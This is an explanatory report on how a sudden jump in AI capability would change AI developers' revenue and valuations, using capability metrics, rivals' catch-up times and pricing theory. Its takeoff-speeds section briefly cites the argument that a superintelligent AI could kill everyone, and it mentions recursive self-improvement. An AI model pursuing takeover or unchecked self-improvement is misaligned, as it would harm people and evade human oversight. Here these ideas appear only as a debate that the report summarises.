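# How a sudden jump in AI capability would affect AI developers' revenue and valuations

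## What a capability jump is and how AI developers are valued

A capability jump is an advance in what AI can do that would have taken much longer at the previous rate of progress, such as two years of improvement in two months. If a single AI developer (a company that trains leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) makes the jump, its sales may rise and its rivals' may fall, and investors may revalue all of these companies well before those sales change. Investors can use ordinary corporate valuation methods to do this, but the inputs are unusually uncertain.

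Suppose developers A and B sell similar models at similar prices, often to the same customers, and then A releases a model far better than anything B has. What each company is now worth depends heavily on A's lead, meaning the time its closest rival needs to match its best model, and on what A earns during the lead and after it ends. Recent leads have been short. In *AI's endless game of thrones*, Axios described OpenAI holding the top position in autumn 2025, followed by Google and then, by spring 2026, Anthropic, with OpenAI closing in again weeks later. Several business executives told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch.

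### Capability, usefulness and revenue

An AI model can become much more capable without becoming much more useful to customers, and it can become much more useful without earning its developer much more money. In an online debate between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky asked what good it does to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when getting permission to sell it takes years. A model that sped up design this much would be a capability jump, but a drug company would gain almost nothing from it.

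Suppose the model could also shorten the approval process by a year. The drug company would gain a great deal. But if B sells a model that does the same, A and B will bid the price down towards the cost of running it, and the drug company and its patients will keep most of the benefit. Yudkowsky argued more generally in the same debate that developers who compete may earn far less than the value they produce.

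Usefulness can also jump while capability grows steadily. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

A developer's revenue also depends on how its models compare with competitors' models. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and roughly $17 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to a little under 50%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Williams raises another possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.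 If Mowshowitz is right, a developer's growth can slow sharply without its models getting any worse.

### Gradual progress or sudden jumps

Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI will advance smoothly or in leaps, particularly on the way to transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did). The economist Robin Hanson first defended the gradual view against Yudkowsky. Christiano later became its best-known advocate, though he still gave a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

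Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If raising a large sum to train a world-changing system is profitable, he argued, then it was almost certainly profitable for somebody else to raise half as much six months earlier, train a weaker system and earn money from it in the meantime. Christiano also expected big leaps mainly where little money had gone before. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, leapt ahead because a large laboratory entered a field that individual programmers had worked in. An industry that has already spent hundreds of billions on research has fewer easy gains left.

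Yudkowsky replied that a small change can have a huge effect when it crosses a threshold. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows without limit at 1.001, though the two piles are nearly identical. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. He expected something similar from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing things, whereas companies work directly on making AI useful and would not overlook a cheap, enormous improvement.

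Yudkowsky also argued that if nearly the same ideas brought even a tenth of the success, some forerunner of Amazon that had thought of almost everything Jeff Bezos did should be worth a tenth as much as Amazon is today, but he knew of none. This is better evidence about markets than about technology, since the failure of Amazon's competitors was not due to one missing idea. That makes it more relevant to investors, because a small difference between products can become a very large difference between companies.

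If progress is gradual, in Alexander's summary, ordinary political and economic competition among many actors determines the outcome. Rivals stay close in capability, and the second-best model limits what the leader can charge. After a sudden jump, one developer could have the only product worth buying, and its rivals' shares might be worth very little.

However, investors can't easily turn either view into a share price. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its trend until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. He did not predict a windfall for shareholders, so an investor who cites him as a reason to pay more for the likely leader is using only part of his argument. Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by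 economic value, to 100% in about three years. A six-month lead would be a sixth of that transition. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that profit margins shrink. In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could not keep selling them at ten times cost, and he offered to bet that its shares would do worse than those of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's shares did far better than TSMC's over the next four years.

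Christiano suggested in 2021 that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product like Codex. Anthropic, whose coding tool drove much of its growth, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Its revenue rose about ninefold and then about twelvefold, which is fairly smooth growth on a logarithmic scale, as Christiano would expect, but much faster than doubling each year. This is only one company's record, and it includes revenue from customers won from rivals.

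### What developers sell and what they pay for

Most of a developer's income comes from selling access to its models. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions. Companies buy a seat for each employee who uses the product, or pay usage fees that rise with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model processes. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, distinguishes these sales from income that developers may seek later, such as royalties on drugs their models help discover.

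Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 ahead of its first public sale of shares, shows that about 80% of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Much of that revenue has no long-term contract behind it, and customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Customers on terms like these could move to developer A soon after a jump, and could leave again just as easily.

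Developers often report their sales as a revenue run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue gives a run rate of about $46 billion, ten times its 2025 revenue. Peterson cautions that run rates are not audited annual revenue, and that developers may differ in whether they count the full price of a sale through a cloud company or only their own share. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Damodaran, a New York University professor who specialises in valuation, argued that investors would use run rates to price OpenAI and Anthropic without really valuing them. A run rate is least reliable just after a jump, because the monthly sales it multiplies by twelve may depend heavily on a temporary lead.

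Computing is the largest cost for AI developers. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and the development of future models. Serving costs grow with sales, but the cost of training a model comes before the first sale and doesn't depend on the number of customers. At those figures, serving costs about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so extra sales after a jump are very profitable as long as prices hold.

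The same cost structure hurts B, because its research bill and its contracts for future computing do not shrink when customers leave. Anthropic alone has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and it owes much of that whether or not anybody uses the capacity. Staff are also expensive. Rijo reports $2.2 billion of pay in shares over the half-year, at a company of about 5,300 people. Distribution is another cost. OpenAI, for example, must give Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

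Valuation depends on the free cash flow margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Reported profit can give a very different picture. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes it had issued that convert into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same months. Even that overstates what is left for shareholders, because Anthropic still has to pay for equipment out of it, and the shares it gives to staff use no cash but reduce existing owners' stake in the company.

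### From future cash to a value today

The present value of a future payment is what it is worth now. Investors prefer money sooner and want compensation for the risk that it never arrives, so they mark future cash down by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. With a discount rate *r*, cash due in *t* years has a present value of

cash ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

At 15%, $100 due in three years is worth about $66 today.

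Nobody can forecast a company's cash year by year forever. An appraiser forecasts some years in detail and adds a terminal value for everything afterwards, usually by assuming steady growth at a rate *g* that is lower than *r*. At the end of the last detailed year the terminal value is

next year's cash ÷ (*r* − *g*),

and the appraiser then discounts it to the present like any other sum. Here is an invented developer with a 15% discount rate and 2% growth after year three:

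| Year | Revenue | Free cash flow margin | Free cash flow | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | −10% | −$4 billion | −$3.5 billion |
| 2 | $80 billion | 10% | $8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 3 | $120 billion | 25% | $30 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 onwards | grows 2% a year | 25% | $30.6 billion in year 4 | $154.8 billion |

The company is worth about $177 billion, and 87% of that is terminal value. With a 10% discount rate and everything else unchanged, it would be worth about $313 billion.

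If a capability jump brings this developer an extra $10 billion of free cash flow in each of the first two years, and then rivals catch up and the extra disappears, the company's value rises by $16 billion, or 9%. If the jump instead earns nothing extra for two years but adds $10 billion in year three, and that addition then grows by 2% a year like the rest of its cash flow, the value rises by $58 billion, or 33%. An investor who looks only at the first two years of sales would wrongly conclude that the first jump is worth more.

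### Why distant years carry so much of the value

A young company often spends more than it earns, so its early years add little to its value or even reduce it. Its largest cash flows come late, and the terminal value combines an unlimited number of them into one figure. Damodaran's textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* describes a start-up's value as resting entirely on future growth. He told the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, that the terminal value makes up 70% to 85% of the total in valuations of young companies. Forecasting more years in detail does not remove this reliance on the terminal value. When Peterson modelled OpenAI and Anthropic over ten years, about three quarters of the value still came from after year ten.

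This is why competent people can disagree tenfold about what one company is worth. In October 2026 the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth $144 billion, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). The same month Damodaran arrived at $1.48 trillion, assuming that revenue would approach $1 trillion in 2036. His best and worst cases for revenue that year were $1.5 trillion and $200 billion, according to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026). *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) argues that such exercises are close to worthless for a company this new, because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Phalippou is right about the inputs, but anyone who buys or sells the shares is betting on some set of them, and a cash flow model at least makes them explicit so that others can dispute them.

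An appraiser first measures the jump and how long rivals need to catch up, then considers prices and market shares, and then the chance that the lead lasts. Next, the appraiser works out how much future revenue today's valuations already require and who would collect the gains, weights the possible outcomes by their probability, and chooses a discount rate. Finally, the appraiser compares the result with how stock and bond prices moved after earlier capability news.

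## Measuring the jump and the time rivals need to catch up

It is most useful to measure a capability jump in time. An appraiser picks a measure of capability, fits a trend to earlier models, and works out when that trend would have reached the new model's score. The size of the jump is the gap between that date and the actual date. The appraiser has to estimate separately how long rivals will take to catch up, because they may improve faster or slower than the old trend.

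### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, applied this method to 37 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, including the size of the largest ship and the length of the longest bridge. For each trend, the researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, rose by about a third of a kelvin a year between 1911 and 1973. In 1987 a new compound raised the record from about 35 to 93 kelvin, equal to well over a century of progress at the old rate.

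AI Impacts found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, since many of the trends were included because someone thought they contained one.

The size of a jump also depended heavily on the measure. The first nuclear weapons represented thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, the measure an investor would care more about.

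The thresholds in that study don't carry over to AI. A ten-year jump in a measure that doubles every few months would be a several-billionfold improvement, while a lead of seven months could be worth a lot of money. The method does carry over, along with some suspicion of anyone who announces a jump after each new release. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible because developers were spending much more on training. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

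### Measuring a jump with time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs the AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

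In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. The size of a jump is then

jump in months = doubling time × log₂(measured horizon ÷ expected horizon).

Suppose developer A releases a model with a horizon of 120 hours when the trend predicts 30. That is four times the prediction, or two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the model is 7.2 months ahead of the trend.

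Comparing the new model with the previous record overstates the jump, because it includes progress that was expected anyway. If the last record was 15 hours, set 3.6 months earlier, and the new model is three doublings above it, the gain equals 10.8 months of progress at the trend rate. One of those doublings was due in the 3.6 months since the record, so the new model is 7.2 months ahead of the trend.

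The doubling time matters as much as the score. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days over the long run and 135 days in 2025. The same fourfold advance would equal about 14 months of progress at the long-run rate and nine months at the 2025 rate. The most recent rate is usually the right one for a valuation because it is closer to rivals' current pace.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of 135 days, the trend predicted about 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6, so the model was roughly three months ahead. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a range from two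 months behind the trend to 14 months ahead of it.

The interval was so wide because the test was nearly saturated. The best models already passed most of its tasks, and few long tasks were left to distinguish a very good model from an extraordinary one. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks. A saturated test can hide a real jump completely, because models that pass nearly every task get nearly the same score.

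The size of a jump depends on a ratio, so an error that inflates every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

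Equal ratios between time horizons may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also warned that difficulty could level off again over some range of longer tasks. If so, a model's time horizon could jump from 30 hours to 120 with only a modest gain in ability.

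### Why pretraining loss gives a much larger answer

Developers can also measure progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures even though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

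In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models. The logarithmic measure they used fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months of progress at the new rate equal more than five years at the old rate. Mechanically applying the AI Impacts method would therefore put OpenAI over four years ahead of its previous trend.

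That conclusion would badly misstate OpenAI's lead, partly because the old trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though later stages of training greatly improved the models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. If so, a rival without that delay may have made some of these gains earlier, in which case part of OpenAI's apparent jump was catching up.

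Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the approaches that worked. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this limitation when he published Anthropic's loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

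Broader capability indexes did not show the sudden break that appeared in the loss data. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is only a hypothesis, but in the meantime investors shouldn't treat the loss figures as a commercial lead when valuing a company. They also can't directly compare OpenAI's loss curve with Anthropic's, because the companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently.

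### Jumps that depend on the test

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize verified the result.

OpenAI's model got its perfect score on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, almost nine points below the 79% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An investor could therefore conclude that either company is ahead, depending on which scores they compare. The perfect score is still meaningful because customers who can use the adapted setup may benefit from it, but it can't go into the same trend as scores from the standard setup.

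Percentage scores also convert poorly into months. The best score on the standard setup rose by almost 80 points in eight months, or about ten points a month. At that rate, Anthropic's nine-point advantage would be worth a little under a month. But scores on a test like this often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest problems remain, so ten points in the middle may take much less work than the last ten. Once a model has scored 100%, the test cannot measure a further jump.

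A jump may also appear on one kind of test and not on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, but not on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning problems. The three measures where progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it may have missed a change there.

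METR's November tests included work that depends more on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer could pull seven months ahead in programming without getting any better at this kind of work.

The difference is larger still in ordinary office conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes. The ratio is rough because he had to convert a general capability index into hours. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing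 much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, two doublings on a benchmark will translate into fewer than two doublings in customers' work.

An appraiser can check the result by repeating the calculation on several measures, including at least one close to what customers pay for. If one test gives a seven-month lead and the others give one or two months, the appraiser should model the seven-month lead only for customers whose work resembles that test.

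### From a jump to a lead

The usual way to measure how far a rival trails is to count the months between the leader reaching a score and the rival's first model matching it. Repeating this for several scores gives a typical gap and a range. A gap in points is hard to interpret on its own, because ten points may represent a week of progress or a year.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. He calculated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026)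 found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

These gaps probably understate how far behind open-weight models are in practice. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind in the spring, rather than the conventional three to six, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. Chinese developers have released much stronger models since then, so eight months may now be too long, but there is still the same reason to add some time to a gap measured on benchmarks.

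A's lead ends when its closest rival catches up. That rival is usually another closed developer and may be only weeks behind. Once an open-weight model catches up, almost any company with enough chips can offer something similar. Both dates matter to a valuation, and people who quote "the gap" often don't say which they mean.

These are gaps in normal times. After an unusual jump, a rival has to make up both the jump and the distance by which it already trailed the trend:

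months to catch up = (jump + earlier gap) ÷ rival's relative pace.

A relative pace of 1 means that the rival advances as fast as the earlier trend. For the 7.2-month jump above, with invented paces:

| Rival | Earlier gap | Relative pace | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer that learns from A's success | 1 month | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Open-weight developer at the trend's pace | 3 months | 1 | 10.2 |
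| Open-weight developer short of chips | 3 months | 0.75 | 13.6 |

A's lead is five and a half months, because the closed developer catches up first. These dates are for matching the model A has already released. If A keeps improving, the rival will still be behind A's newest model at that point, although customers may no longer care much about the difference.

### What speeds rivals up or slows them down

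Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a better model. The rival sends A's model a very large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The rival needs access to A's model, but not its parameters or knowledge of how A trained it, so distillation normally begins when A puts the model on sale. A can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

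It is unclear how much time distillation saves. Second Thoughts describes Chinese developers as relying substantially on American models for training data and for ideas about what to work on, and suggests that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats the cost and effectiveness of distillation as unresolved. A developer that only copies A's answers will find it hard to overtake A. It seems reasonable to assume that distillation meaningfully affects how soon rivals get close to A but has much less effect on whether they overtake it.

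Researchers who change jobs can tell their new employers which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, which rivals can't learn through distillation. This matters more now that the leading American developers publish little about their methods. The effect is hard to quantify, and it can also favour A, since a successful developer attracts staff from its rivals. Even without hiring anyone, rivals learn from a jump that the result is possible, which makes spending on the same goal easier to justify.

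Chip shortages have the opposite effect. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can get, both for training models and for running them. Taboga describes the case of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability, but it produced text at less than half the speed of the two models above it. Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. Moonshot had nearly caught up in capability, but it could not have taken over many of A's customers. An appraiser should therefore estimate separately when a rival can match the model's capability and when it can serve a matching model at scale.

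This second date comes sooner when running costs fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three and a quarter months. If that rate held for A's new model, a rival that matched it seven months later could run its own model for less than a quarter of what A's cost to run at launch, and so serve over four times as many customers with the same spending on computing. Individual cases vary widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

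The cost of the best available model doesn't fall in the same way. Second Thoughts quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who points out that this year's leading capabilities may be very cheap next year even as the leading model gets more expensive. A's older models lose their value quickly even if A stays ahead. An appraiser who applies the 13-fold fall to A's newest model would get its costs badly wrong.

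### Unreleased models

Everything so far concerns models that outsiders can test. Developers also have unreleased models, which can be considerably better. In spring 2026, only Anthropic's own engineers and some customers doing cybersecurity work could use its best model, Claude Mythos.

Including internal models can change the estimated trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could be consistent with Anthropic making one sudden step with Mythos and otherwise keeping to its old pace. With internal models included, the data fit a faster pace better. METR estimated this pace at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Investors who saw only the public models might expect progress to return to its old pace after Mythos. They might then overestimate how long Anthropic's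 rivals, moving at the industry's new pace, would need to catch up, or underestimate what Anthropic would release next.

Some unreleased models are only slightly ahead of public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user compared two of Anthropic's internal models with public models that had the same dates on METR's chart. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on a capability index that was rising by about 29 points a year, which put them only about three weeks ahead.

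Outsiders can rarely check how large a developer's lead is. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a step towards recursive self-improvement, Anthropic let it see much of its internal data but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reason to think the hidden information is commercially valuable, but it doesn't show how large the lead is.

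Unreleased models on both sides affect how long a lead lasts. Suppose developer A sells a model seven months ahead of the one developer B sells, and B has an unreleased model five months ahead of its public one. B can cut the gap to two months by releasing it. If A also has an unreleased model five months ahead of the one it sells, A can restore the seven-month gap, provided it is willing to release that model and has enough chips to serve it.

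For the same reason, a model's release date is often the wrong date to use for its capabilities. A may have used the model internally for months before announcing it, and most customers may have to wait months more. Measurement adds a further delay, because METR takes at least a week or two to measure each model, and it skips some models entirely. An appraiser forecasting revenue should count from the date ordinary customers can buy the model. Estimating how far ahead A's researchers are requires the date they first had it, which an outsider can usually give only as a range.

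## How much a developer can charge for a better model

A developer earns from a lead only what customers will pay for it, which depends on what else they could buy. Economists' models of how competing sellers set prices produce very different estimates of how much a developer gains by pulling ahead of a rival, so an appraiser has to choose the pricing model that fits the developer's customers.

### When the models are interchangeable

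Suppose customers see no difference between developer A's model and developer B's, and either developer could serve the whole market at a cost of $1 per task. If A charges $5, B can take every customer by charging $4.99. A then has a reason to charge $4.98, and the undercutting continues until both charge about $1, which leaves neither developer anything to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

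Bertrand competition is a sensible starting point for any capability that several developers have matched, especially if an open-weight model has matched it, but it is probably still too pessimistic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can buy access to hundreds of models through a single interface. Many companies there host the same open-weight models, so they sell almost the same thing, yet their prices varied widely. For some models, the standard deviation of the hosts' prices was as high as 1.7 times the average. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, which may explain part of the variation.

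### When one model is better and customers are alike

Now suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer if A's model does it and $7 if B's does, and serving it costs either developer $1. B can't go below $1 without losing money, and at that price the customer would be $6 better off. A has to leave the customer at least as much, so it can charge just under $4. This is limit pricing:

A's highest price = B's cost + (value of A's model − value of B's model).

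A's margin is $3, which is the extra value of its model. If A's model cost $3 to run, its price would be the same but its margin would be only $1. If a third developer offered a model worth $9 at a cost of $1, A's price would fall to $2, however far behind B was. Forecasters often start from the full $10 that A's model is worth and wrongly assume that the leader can charge a large part of it.

Limit pricing works best for large contracts that A negotiates one at a time, because A can set a separate limit for each customer. With a single public price, A charges the same to customers who value quality differently. The better seller can sometimes still take the whole market, as *Quality Choice in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (1996) describes, but only if its premium is no more than the customer who values quality least would pay for the extra quality. A may earn more by charging a higher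 price and leaving some customers to B.

### When customers value quality differently

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, and then set prices. Customers all agree on which product is better, which economists call vertical differentiation, but richer customers will pay more for it. Two firms with equal quality drive each other's prices to zero, as in Bertrand competition, while two firms with different qualities both make money.

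In a simplified version, each customer places a value *v* on quality, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model of quality *s* is worth *v* × *s* to the customer, who buys one unit from whichever developer offers the better deal, or buys nothing. Serving customers costs nothing. A's quality and price are *s*1 and *p*1, and B's are *s*2 and *p*2.

A customer is indifferent between the two models when *v* = (*p*1 − *p*2) ÷ (*s*1 − *s*2). Everyone with a higher valuation buys from A. Customers with lower valuations buy from B, down to *v* = *p*2 ÷ *s*2, below which they buy nothing. If each developer chooses the price that earns it the most given the other's price, the results are

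*p*1 = 2·*s*1·(*s*1 − *s*2) ÷ (4·*s*1 − *s*2)

*p*2 = *s*2·(*s*1 − *s*2) ÷ (4·*s*1 − *s*2)

A's share of revenue = 4·*s*1 ÷ (4·*s*1 + *s*2).

Ecchia and Lambertini (1998), in *Market Coverage and the Existence of Equilibrium in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, derive the same prices with production costs included. Here is what happens if A starts slightly ahead of B and then makes a jump:

| | Before the jump | After the jump |
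|---|---|---|
| Quality of A's model | 1 | 1.8 |
| Quality of B's model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A's price | 0.065 | 0.514 |
| B's price | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| Customers who buy from A | 65% | 57% |
| Customers who buy from B | 32% | 29% |
| A's revenue | 0.042 | 0.294 |
| B's revenue | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| A's share of revenue | 82% | 89% |

Serving costs nothing in this example, so revenue equals profit before research and other fixed costs. A's profit rises about sevenfold, while its share of revenue rises by only seven percentage points.

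*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) defines quality, *s*, as what customers would pay, so an appraiser can't simply enter benchmark scores for it. The paper converts between the two with a parameter for how quickly the returns to quality diminish. At one setting, the price customers will pay rises in a straight line with quality, and at others it flattens out. Doubling a benchmark score may therefore far less than double *s*.

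### Why profit rises so much more than revenue share

Both prices depend on the gap in quality, which grows ninefold in the example, from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the jump, A can't charge much because B's model is nearly as good. Afterwards, A charges eight times as much and loses few customers. A's revenue rises sevenfold because the industry's total revenue rises 6.5-fold and A's share of it rises only 1.09-fold.

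A's share could not have risen much further, because in this model the better developer always has at least 80% of revenue, however small its advantage. A forecast that focuses on market share would miss nearly all of A's gain.

B's revenue also rises, almost fourfold. Shaked and Sutton prove that, in general, both firms in their model earn more when the better product improves, because they no longer have to compete so hard on price. Even if B had been the leader, by 1 to 0.9, before A jumped to 1.8, B's revenue would have fallen by only 10%. However, their model assumes that customers can spend as much as the product is worth to them. If customers had fixed AI budgets, A's higher prices would leave them with less to spend on B.

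The sevenfold gain also requires A to raise its price. If A keeps charging 0.065 after the jump and B responds by cutting its own price, A serves 95% of customers and collects 99% of the revenue, but its own revenue rises by only 47%. Compared with raising its price, A gets a larger market share but about a fifth of the profit.

### What developers have charged so far

Developers have mostly kept their prices steady and let better models bring in more sales. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared OpenRouter sales with list prices between February 2024 and October 2026. They found that developers of closed models changed a model's price in fewer than 5% of the months it was on sale. Anthropic never changed the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accounted for more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Newer versions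 didn't necessarily cost more either. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices.

Customers therefore got more capability for the same money. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, almost entirely because developers released new models rather than cutting the prices of old ones. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* interprets the common flat rate per token as a sign that developers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit.

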